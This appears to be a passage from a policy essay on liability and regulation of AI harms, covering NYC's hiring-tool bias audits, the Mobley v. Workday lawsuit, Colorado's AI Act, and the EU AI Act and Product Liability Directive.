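All these calculations treat harm as an amount of money that someone can estimate. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, warned lawmakers about this way of thinking. She observed that the United States and the European Union were both turning to risk regulation, which uses tools such as impact assessments to reduce a technology's dangers. She argued that such regulation works best for harms that are easy to quantify and tends to overlook other harms and the people who suffer them, who are often already marginalised.

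In the example, if a regulator can put a figure on only $40 million of the $100 million harm, it will calculate that the precaution prevents $1.6 million of expected harm and reject it because it costs $2 million. Courts also have to put a price on injuries, but they do so for a particular person who can describe what happened. Much of the harm from hiring software is the unfairness itself, so a standard that counted only lost wages would be too weak.

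Kaminski also objects that risk regulation can present policy decisions as if they were technical. For example, choosing among the many mathematical definitions of fairness can look like a detail for engineers to settle, but the choice determines which applicants lose out.

Her point about compensation shows a limit of Shavell's framework. The condition for liability counts only what a company expects to pay, so a fine paid to the treasury deters the company as much as damages paid to the victim. In the example, a 1% chance of a $100 million harm remains even after the company takes the precaution. If a standard replaces liability, the victims bear that loss, and an audit doesn't compensate them either.

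The remaining risk also affects whether a company should offer a system at all. Kaminski says that risk regulation is usually meant to fix a technology so that people can use it, and seldom addresses whether they should. Shavell (1986) made a similar point about safety regulation, which lets a company go ahead once it has followed the rules, whatever harm remains. Suppose a system is worth $2.5 million to its maker. Under a standard alone, the company buys the $2 million precaution and launches. But the precaution and the remaining expected harm together cost society $3 million, so the system should stay off the market. Strict liability would stop the launch if the company could pay and its victims would sue. Otherwise, only a ban or a refusal of permission would stop it.

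Her objections are good reasons not to let standards replace lawsuits, but weaker reasons to do without standards. Someone who never learns of an injury gets no compensation from a court.

### The case for relying on liability

Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, would go much further and make liability the main instrument. They think the draft EU AI Act tries to extend product-safety law to a technology it doesn't fit.

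The draft required the data behind high-risk systems to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. Kretschmer and colleagues argue that developers usually can't know whether data meet this test, since they would need a complete or representative picture of the world to compare them with. Even the whole public internet lacks whatever people chose not to publish. Good data also go out of date as the world changes. Kretschmer and colleagues are equally sceptical of the draft's requirement for human oversight. People can't review every output, a sample may miss rare failures, and a reviewer who spots a problem may be too slow to stop it.

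One proposal divides liability according to where the problem comes from and whether the system keeps being updated. In one example, a camera system reads number plates at a parking garage. If the country changes the design of its plates, the developer should have to supply an update. If someone drives in with a fake plate, the garage operator, who deployed the system, should bear the loss. The developer and the deployer should be jointly liable for a chatbot that keeps learning from its users, because users can feed it misleading data and neither company can prevent that alone. Companies that keep updating a system should also have to correct unlawful outputs quickly, and developers should not be able to pass this duty on to their customers by contract.

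In Shavell's terms, this is mainly an argument about who knows more. It is persuasive where a rule would have to define good data for thousands of different uses. It also fills a gap in his model, which has a single injurer and so doesn't address whether the developer or the deployer should pay.

The proposal does less to fix the other two weaknesses of liability. A duty to correct unlawful outputs works well if a chatbot repeats a false accusation, because the victim can point to the sentence and the company can remove it. But it does little for a job applicant who never learns why the software rejected them, or for the owners of a million computers that a worm has already wrecked. A small developer may not be able to pay for either harm. Kretschmer and colleagues accept that society may ban some systems outright, so they don't rely on liability alone.

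### Irreversible and fast harms

A dollar figure for H doesn't show whether money can repair the harm. The journal article *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* concludes that where compensation is only partial, as with death or serious injury, negligence liability alone is inefficient and the best policy may combine it with safety standards. This strengthens the case for preventive rules even for companies that could pay any judgment.

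Lawsuits are also slow. The jury in the Florida crash reached its verdict more than six years after the accident. Slow lawsuits can still deter a company that foresees the verdict, because it can take precautions from the start. But many companies learn what courts expect only from earlier cases, and AI developers now release new models every few months. By the time a court explains what was wrong with one model, its developer may have replaced it several times.

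The choice between standards and audits depends partly on how fast the harm spreads. A biased hiring score harms applicants one at a time, so a yearly audit can prevent most of the harm even if it misses the first few months. A computer worm can spread across the world in hours, so measures that begin after its release won't help much, and safeguards have to be in place beforehand.

Who bears the loss also matters. A company's customers can sometimes refuse a dangerous product or demand a lower price, which gives the company a reason to be careful even without lawsuits. Job applicants and pedestrians can't bargain with the company this way. If strict liability makes the company pay for their injuries, it will probably pass part of the cost on to its customers. Under a negligence rule, or a standard combined with a full safe harbour, people harmed by a careful company bear their own losses.

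### Questions for each case

These arguments lead to six questions about any AI harm:

1. Does anyone know which precautions work, and is it the company, the regulator or neither?
2. Would the people harmed find out, and could they prove what caused it?
3. Could the company pay for the worst harm it might plausibly cause?
4. How much would it cost to check for the precaution, and how often would an auditor notice that it was missing?
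5. Can money repair the harm, and would there be time to stop it once it had begun?
6. Who bears the loss that remains after the company has done everything the law requires?

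## Hiring software: New York City's bias audits and the Workday lawsuit

Rejected applicants can rarely tell whether hiring software discriminated against them. Since July 2023, New York City has tried to find out by requiring employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias and to publish the results. Derek Mobley is trying to find out by suing Workday over his rejections by employers that use its software. The audits cover race and sex, but the largest group in Mobley's lawsuit alleges age discrimination.

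### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. It covers software that replaces or substantially assists human judgment in hiring or promotion. Under the city's narrow definition of those terms, an employer needs an audit only if it relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same model, and only the one that gave its scores more weight than any other factor would need an audit.

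DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists three duties for employers that use AI hiring tools in New York City. The employer must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the audit on its website, and tell candidates that it will use the tool. An independent auditor is an expert with no financial stake in the company or in the outcome of the audit, although the employer chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

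The auditor compares applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For each group, the auditor works out the selection rate, meaning the share of applicants whom the tool advances, and divides it by the rate of the most successful group. The result is the impact ratio. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 36 of 160 women:

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
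|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 160 | 36 | 22.5% | 0.75 |

Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, and this tool's ratio is below that threshold. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the main federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". In small samples, the ratio can change a lot by chance. If three more women had advanced, it would have been 0.81. Even if the tool treated men and women identically, chance would produce a gap this wide in about one sample in nine. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, chance would very rarely produce such a gap.

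Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. An employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.4, if the audit is less than a year old and the summary is online. Other discrimination laws still apply, and a rejected applicant could cite the published ratio in a lawsuit.

When a tool gives each applicant a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor calculates what share of each group scored above the median. The employer may use the scores differently. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 15 of them are men, men are three times as likely as women to get an interview.

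### Eighteen audit reports from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a determined job applicant would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. The 391 employers sampled were mostly companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results apply more to professional jobs than to warehouse or shop jobs. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

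These figures do not mean that 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer without a published report may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, a judgment the rules leave almost entirely to the employer. It may be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or keeping a completed audit private. It may also have sent its notices by email or posted everything on a page the students missed. Some of this conduct is lawful and some is not, but outsiders can't tell which explanation applies. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

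Employers' replies to the researchers were consistent with this. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, so the law had changed its behaviour without producing an audit.

Employers with bad audit results may not be publishing them. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market break that rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken its report down before the students began their search. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups.

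An employer with a bad audit result has a financial reason to hide it. The penalty for breaking the law is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues convert to a maximum of $547,500 a year. If the employer puts the chance of paying that maximum at 5%, the expected cost of not publishing is about $27,000. A discrimination lawsuit that uses the published ratio as evidence could cost far more. The employers whose results applicants most need to see therefore have the strongest reason not to publish them. Applicants would now probably have to bring such a lawsuit themselves, because federal agencies have retreated from disparate-impact cases.

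### What the published audits leave out

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every audit that employers, vendors and auditors published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central register and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had one of these audits. An industry report found that over 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, though not all of that software would need an audit.

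Many audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and the missing data can change the result. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 40 of 160 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.83. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women and none advanced, the true ratio is 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues allow for missing data and show that many of the audited tools could have ratios below four fifths (0.8). This doesn't prove that the ratios were that low, but a ratio just above 0.8 is weak evidence of fairness if the auditor doesn't know the race or sex of many applicants.

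They also criticise the way audits combine data. The city lets employers that use the same vendor's model pool their figures. If a tool favours men at one company and women equally strongly at another, the pooled ratio can be 1 even though the tool is biased at both. Wright and colleagues found 18 reports, but only 13 were distinct because some employers had posted the same document as their vendor.

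An audit under this law does not test for age or disability bias, so even a perfect one would miss two of Mobley's three complaints. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes the omission partly to industry lobbying.

### One problem or seventeen

The New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits, as DLA Piper reports. The problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and how companies posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

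All 32 companies had already published an audit, so they were presumably among those trying hardest to comply. The department had written procedures for such checks and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but it used neither.

The department relied on complaints to find violations but received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was advised to complain to the employer. The Comptroller concluded that the department had the power to investigate on its own initiative but rarely used it, whereas Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give it no such power.

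The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without complaints or to fully investigate those the Comptroller had identified. In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the New York City Council ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

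### Can a software vendor be an employer?

Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50. Another was for a job much like the one he was already doing as a contractor at Hewlett Packard. Software could infer his race, sex and approximate age from his CV, which lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college.

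The federal laws Mobley relies on prohibit discrimination by employers and employment agencies, and Workday says it is neither. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it did not show how these laws applied to a software vendor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* He then filed a more detailed complaint, and one of his legal theories succeeded.

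Lin explained why in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The laws count "any agent" of an employer as an employer, so a party that takes over one of an employer's traditional functions, such as rejecting applicants, can be liable. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had handed over this function by letting its software reject some candidates and recommend others. It made no difference to Lin whether a person or a program did the screening.

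Lin's theory does not cover every software company. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program only carried out the employer's choice. Lin also did not accept the argument that Workday was an employment agency, since Mobley had found the vacancies himself.

Workday argued that the word "agent" makes employers responsible for what their agents do, without making the agents themselves liable. Lin replied that Workday had raised this argument too late and that the wording of the laws contradicted it. She also described a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that rejects graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers that buy it. The employers would not have discriminated intentionally, because they wouldn't know what the tool did.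 Unless the vendor counted as their agent, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

The agency theory can hold the vendor liable, and the vendor is best placed to correct a biased tool for all its customers at once. New York City's law puts duties only on employers, who usually lease their tools and cannot see how the models work. Their auditors often can't either.

### Discrimination without intent

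Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. Even if Workday knew that its tools had unequal effects, she held, knowledge alone does not show that it intended them. The disparate-impact claims survived because they don't require intent. The plaintiff has to show three things:

1. a significant disparity that disadvantages a protected group;
2. a specific employment practice;
3. a causal link between the practice and the disparity.

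An impact ratio can show that women advanced at a lower rate than men, but not what in the tool caused the difference. Even if a practice has unequal effects, an employer can defend it by showing that the job requires it.

At this early stage Mobley only had to make his allegations plausible. Lin thought the number of rejections, their timing and his claims about biased training data were enough. She noted that a range of employers, all using Workday, had rejected him. These allegations are a reasonable basis for letting a case proceed but weak evidence that the software discriminated, since a person can fail to get 100 jobs for many reasons.

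The age claim has another weakness. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have ruled that existing employees can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination law but job applicants cannot. Lin disagrees. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately, Law360 reported. Workday can raise it again after a final judgment, and a ruling in its favour would probably end the federal age claims of everyone who has joined the lawsuit.

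### From one applicant to more than 15,000

In May 2025, Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let Mobley invite other applicants to join the age claim. In this type of collective action, people become plaintiffs only if they choose to join. The invitation covered people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". People qualified only if Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending them, and either the employer had received that result or the software had rejected them automatically.

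Workday objected that it does not recommend anyone. Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares an application with the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She wrote that someone with a low score could count as having been denied a recommendation, though the two sides still had to settle the cutoff.

Workday also argued that the applicants had too little in common, because employers choose which features to turn on and applicants differ in their qualifications. Lin answered that the main question, whether the system disadvantages people over 40, is the same for all of them. To get an order to stop discrimination, applicants would need to show only that they had to compete on unequal terms, not that they would otherwise have got the job. Their qualifications could matter later, when the court considered damages.

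The company said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period, so the invitation might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to deny them notice. Her ruling was preliminary, and its only immediate effect was to allow notices to go out. In July 2025 she extended the group to people screened by HiredScore, whose AI features Workday had acquired, and in December she approved a plan for the notices. More than 15,000 people have since joined, a tiny fraction of those who might qualify.

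### California law

On 22 June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California's employment-discrimination law, even for applicants who live outside the state. The plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs, develops and operates its screening tools at its California headquarters, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Workday did not dispute this, according to HR Dive. If the ruling survives, a state where a vendor is based can apply its discrimination law to that vendor's customers across the country. New York City has no such power over vendors based elsewhere.

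Lin revived a disability claim in the same ruling. A cancer survivor with asthma alleges that the software screens out people whose employment history shows signs of medical leave or treatment. Lin dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure for adding it. Workday says the allegations in the lawsuit are false, The American Bazaar reported.

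### Workday's attempt to break up the case

By September 2026 the plaintiffs were seeking permission to represent nationwide classes of applicants, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The classes would cover race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to dissolve the existing age collective. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

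The plaintiffs argue that they should be able to sue together because Workday's screening system put them all at a disadvantage, and statistics can show its overall effect even if the effect varies between employers. Workday replies that there is no single system. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features, trained them on different data and left each customer to configure them. Candidate Skills Match and Spotlight compare applications with vacancies, while Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to reconsider. A finding that one feature disadvantages older people would not show that the others do.

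Workday also says there is "no evidence" that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people in the age collective. The objection is serious because the collective should include only people whom the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened. But applicants have no records of their own to check whether they were scored. Workday acknowledged in 2025 that it can see which customers have turned on AI features and, with those customers' consent, look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score.

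Another of its arguments is that the plaintiffs describe the same result, rejection or silence, from applying to 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and to nearly 500 that had not. This hurts the plaintiffs' case less than it seems to, because most job applications fail anyway. Suppose an older applicant gets an interview from 2% of applications without the software and 1% with it. If they sent 100 applications of each kind, they would expect two interviews without the software and one with it. They would hardly notice the difference, even though the software had halved their chances.

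To detect such an effect, an expert would have to compare success rates for thousands of applicants of known age. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the case data do not include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. If so, this is the most serious weakness in the age claim. Lin had suggested in 2025 that the parties could use graduation years in place of age to decide whom to notify. The same method might work for comparing success rates, although some applicants leave those years out.

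### What the audits and the lawsuit revealed

The audits let anyone see selection rates by race and sex without a lawyer or a court order. The lawsuit has produced no comparable public figures in nearly four years, but it has revealed more about how hiring software works, including the labels recruiters see, and about who uses it.

Wright and colleagues couldn't say how many employers were breaking New York's law because they didn't know how many used the tools it covers. Of the roughly 600 employers in Workday's comparison, fewer than one in five had turned on a disputed feature. Those employers are not a random sample, and some may use other vendors' tools, but the figure makes it more plausible that many of the employers without an audit report had no such tool to audit.

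The lawsuit also revealed that Workday has its own bias-testing data, but not the results. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make the company hand the data over. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that the judge held the data to be protected by attorney-client privilege because Workday's lawyers had selected them. A company that tests through its lawyers can therefore keep the results secret even from people who are suing it. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider a privileged review of their existing New York audits. Only a legal duty to publish, such as New York's, forces companies to release results even when they are unfavorable, and New York barely enforces that duty.

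Neither the audits nor the lawsuit has yet shown how any of these tools treats older applicants. Requiring vendors to keep each score and the applicant's age, where known, would help auditors and courts, but vendors would have to protect the data and keep it from recruiters.

### Colorado's duty of care

Local Law 144 does not specify how developers should build a fair tool, and a disparate-impact ruling would come years after the design decisions. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 tried to fill this gap with a duty of reasonable care, which would have applied to both developers and deployers of high-risk systems. A company that carried out the act's specific duties, such as impact assessments for deployers, would have been presumed to have used reasonable care. The state attorney general could have challenged that presumption, but applicants could not have sued under the act.

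This would have added to disparate-impact law without replacing it. A company that did everything reasonable would meet a duty of care even if its tool still disadvantaged older people, but it could still be liable under disparate-impact law, where care alone is no defence. The attorney general, though, could have acted against a careless developer without showing that it was an employer's agent or waiting for a rejected applicant to work out what had happened.

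None of this was tested, because the state switched to a law based mainly on notices before the duties took effect. New York's experience is discouraging for that approach, since the Cornell students found so few notices on employers' websites. A notice sent to each applicant would be more useful than one on a careers page. If it named the software that scored the application, the applicant could answer Workday's objection that there is no evidence its AI ever scored them.

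## High-risk systems in the European Union: technical standards and product liability

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for the developers of hiring software and many other "high-risk" systems, and leaves the engineering detail to standards bodies. Neither New York nor Colorado told developers how to build a fair hiring tool. A separate EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay when defective software injures someone.

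Suppose a company sells triage software to hospitals. The software reads each arriving patient's symptoms, pulse and blood pressure and scores how urgently they need a doctor. If it scores a patient with a heart attack too low, that patient may wait three hours. The EU's AI Act and Product Liability Directive would both apply to this software.

### When a system counts as high-risk

The AI Act can treat a system as high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside check under EU safety law. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is a medical device and usually needs such a check. A system can also be high-risk because its developer intends it for a sensitive use listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring, education, policing or emergency triage. Emergency triage software would therefore be high-risk even if medical-device law did not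 cover it. The Act does not cover military systems.

A developer can claim an exemption for a system on the AI Act's high-risk list if it performs only a minor task, such as sorting documents. Systems that profile people, such as software that scores patients from their health data, can't use this exemption. Other cases are harder to classify. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the Commission's draft guidelines on classification coincided with the Act's first amendments in July 2026, just before the high-risk duties were originally due to start.

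The developer of a high-risk system must:

- look for risks and reduce them throughout the system's life;
- train and test it on suitable data, and check the data for bias;
- keep technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
- give deployers clear instructions;
- design it so that people can oversee and override it;
- make it accurate, robust and secure against attack.

These requirements are broad. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. It also requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. This wording on data partly addresses Kretschmer and colleagues' objection that the draft demanded perfect data. But the Act doesn't specify how many patients over 80 the triage company's data should include, or how often its software may miss a heart attack.

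### Who checks the system

Before selling the software, the company must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the software meets the Act's requirements. The Act requires an outside body to assess some systems and lets developers assess others themselves.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Software for hiring, credit scoring, education or ranking emergency calls | The developer |
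| Face recognition and other biometric systems | The developer, if it applies harmonised standards in full; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in medical devices, lifts and other products that already need an outside check | A notified body, under the procedure in that product's own safety law |

A notified body is an organisation that a national government has approved to assess products. It is an independent auditor, although the manufacturer chooses and pays it. A notified body for medical devices would assess the triage software against both the AI requirements and the medical ones.

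A developer that assesses its own system checks its quality management, its technical documentation and whether the design process matches them. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. It has to repeat the assessment only if it changes the system substantially. New York City requires an outside audit of hiring software every year. The EU assessment covers far more than selection rates, but no outsider has to see it before the software goes on sale. Authorities can inspect it later, and fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum in New York is about half a million dollars a year.

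Harmonised standards make either kind of assessment easier. If the triage company follows a harmonised standard on accuracy testing, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The company may use another method, but then it has to show that its method is good enough.

### The missing standards

In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on ten subjects by April 2025. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, missed the deadline. In 2026, Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counted 18 published documents from the committee and 35 in development. The published ones include a report on environmentally sustainable AI and competence requirements for professional AI ethicists. The standards that matter more to the triage company, on risk management and trustworthiness, were still drafts. According to CEN-CENELEC's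 *AI Risk Management* (2026), the risk-management draft went out for comment only in May.

The main standard so far is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it as a guide to setting up and improving an organisation's quality management system. It covers how the triage company should organise its work, but not how accurate its software should be.

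It is also unclear whether EN 18286 gives any legal protection yet. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews a finished standard against the Act. Companies get the presumption of conformity only after the EU's Official Journal cites the standard. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, lists EN 18286 as a harmonised standard that took effect on 14 October 2026. But CEN's mid-year entry marks it "Not Harmonized", and neither source records a citation in the Official Journal.

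The committee was delayed partly because it had little existing work to adapt. The international standard on AI risk covers threats to an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act covers threats to other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission also requested the standards before legislators had agreed on the Act's final text. Finally, standards bodies need consensus among national delegations, which is slow to reach on a contested subject.

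In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the development of standards. Normally, national members comment and vote on a draft in an "enquiry", then hold a formal vote on the revised text. Under the new procedure, a draft that passes the enquiry skips the formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure.

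### The Digital Omnibus

Companies were due to comply with most of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026, but had hardly any standards to follow. Six days before that date, the EU postponed the duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the duties now apply to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, from 2 December 2027. AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

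In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the duties a few months after it confirmed that standards were ready, with the same two dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, which let companies plan and prevent anyone from delaying the law further by stalling in a committee. But if the standards are late again, the triage company will have to meet the duties without them.

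Besides delaying some requirements, the Omnibus banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the starting date as 2 December 2026. A ban can start quickly because companies can stop selling a product without waiting for technical standards. The Omnibus also widened the legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This eases the conflict between privacy and fairness that Guha and colleagues described.

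Patients and job applicants bear the risks of the delay. Those risks could last beyond the new dates because the Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate, later deadline. Still, the original date would have been hard to defend, because companies would have had to make their systems "appropriately" accurate with no agreed way to measure accuracy, and would have paid for legal opinions before paying for any testing.

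### The case for standards

A standard can set out how to test triage software in useful detail, which a law can't. It can specify how many patients to test the software on, how to find out which of them were really in danger, and which age groups to report separately. EVS, Estonia's standards body, relays CEN-CENELEC's argument that harmonised standards create legal certainty and "help turn regulation into usable engineering practice".

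Uniform test methods also matter because the EU market spans 27 countries. Without them, a notified body in Germany could reject a test that one in Portugal accepts, and developers could choose the more lenient assessor. A hospital comparing two products would not know whether "95% accurate" meant the same thing for both.

Standards are also easier to revise than laws, at least in theory. A committee can change a test without asking Parliament and the member states to amend the Act, and JTC 21 plans to begin each new version as soon as it publishes the previous one. But EN 18286 took about three years from the Commission's request, so a test written for today's models may reach companies after they have moved on to other models.

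### Objections to leaving the detail to committees

Companies have the money and staff to send engineers to years of committee meetings, while patients' groups and trade unions usually don't. A group writing a report on AI standardisation brought a case before the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. In the winter of 2024–25, the group questioned the Commission about the transparency of CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on JTC 21.

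Companies often know best which tests work, and this was Shavell's argument for leaving safety decisions to them. The Commission also reviews the resulting standards, and CEN and CENELEC say that their enquiries are open to all stakeholders. But the faster procedure weakens the enquiry as a safeguard. If a patients' group finds a flaw in a draft that still passes, the committee can publish the flawed version and deal with the comment later.

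The public also usually has to pay to read standards. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and that the Commission had been wrong to refuse access to several, including some on toy safety. A patient who wants to know what tests her hospital's software passed has at least as strong an interest in access as someone who wants to read toy safety standards.

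Some choices in a standard are value judgments. Suppose 200 patients arrive each day and ten of them are in danger. With a low cutoff, the software flags nine of the ten, along with 50 patients who could have waited. With a high cutoff, it flags eight of the ten and only 20 others. The low cutoff gets one more endangered patient to a doctor quickly, but many people wait longer behind the extra 30. Engineers can measure this trade-off, but their training does not settle which cutoff to choose.

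Fundamental rights raise a related difficulty for standards. Suppose the software misses 5% of the men in danger and 10% of the women. A standards committee has to decide in advance, from averages over a test group, whether such a gap is acceptable. A court hearing a woman's discrimination claim has to decide whether there was a good enough reason to treat her differently, and the answer may depend on facts that no committee foresaw.

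The Act partly addresses this problem. The presumption of conformity applies only to the Act's own requirements, so a woman can still sue under equality law. Authorities can act against a system that meets every requirement but still endangers people. Public hospitals must assess the effects on patients' rights before they first use such software. If the standards neglect fundamental rights, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", and companies that follow them get the same presumption.

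It would be better for committees to decide how to measure the gap between men and women, and for legislators or health authorities to decide how large a gap is too large. The Act instead leaves the meaning of "appropriate" to whoever writes the standard or, if there is no standard, initially to the developer.

### Software as a product

The AI Act gives an injured patient no right to compensation. She can seek it under the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies first supply or bring into use on or after 9 December 2026. Rules from 1985 still apply to older products.

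The directive covers software whether it runs on a hospital's own computers or in the cloud, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*. In the US, courts are still arguing about whether product liability law covers software. The directive exempts free and open-source software if its developers supply it outside any business, but a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable for defects in that software.

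Liability under the directive is strict, but the patient must still show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts consider how the software learns after its release, how people can be expected to use it, who its users are and whether it was secure. If a product is meant to prevent harm, as triage software is, they also consider whether it failed to do so. A product is not defective merely because a better product or a newer version exists.

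Manufacturers can also be responsible for what happens after the sale. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, a German report on the new law, Nicolas (2026) explains that courts will consider a company's ability to fix problems through updates. If the triage company learns that its software misjudges diabetic patients and does nothing, it can't defend itself by arguing that the software seemed safe when it was sold.

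The patient can sue the manufacturer, the maker of a defective component or, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or representative. Anyone who substantially modifies the software and puts it back into use counts as a manufacturer, which could include a hospital that retrains it. Each party liable for the same damage owes the full amount, and under Austria's draft law they can't exclude or limit this liability in advance. Companies can still agree among themselves who bears the cost.

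None of this helps an injured person if the liable company can't pay. Member states may set up compensation schemes for such cases, but Slovakia, one of the first to adopt the new rules, chose not to.

### How an injured patient could prove her case

Suppose a woman with a heart attack gets a low score, waits three hours and suffers lasting heart damage. Under the old rules, she would have had to prove what was wrong with software whose workings only the company could see.

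Now she first presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as the hospital's record of the score and the wait. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results for women, but it must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, so handing over a million lines of logs may not be enough.

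The court must presume that the software was defective if any of these is true:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the software broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

Once she has proved a defect, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. Heart damage after a delayed diagnosis would probably qualify. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it likely caused the damage. The company can rebut each presumption, for example by showing that a nurse ignored the score and that the ward was full.

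These rules make liability more likely, which in Shavell's model increases the incentive to take precautions. They could also expose more internal testing than American law does. In the United States, Workday was able to keep its bias tests secret under attorney-client privilege. Reed Smith warns that many EU countries do not protect communications with in-house lawyers, although the protection for outside lawyers may still be strong.

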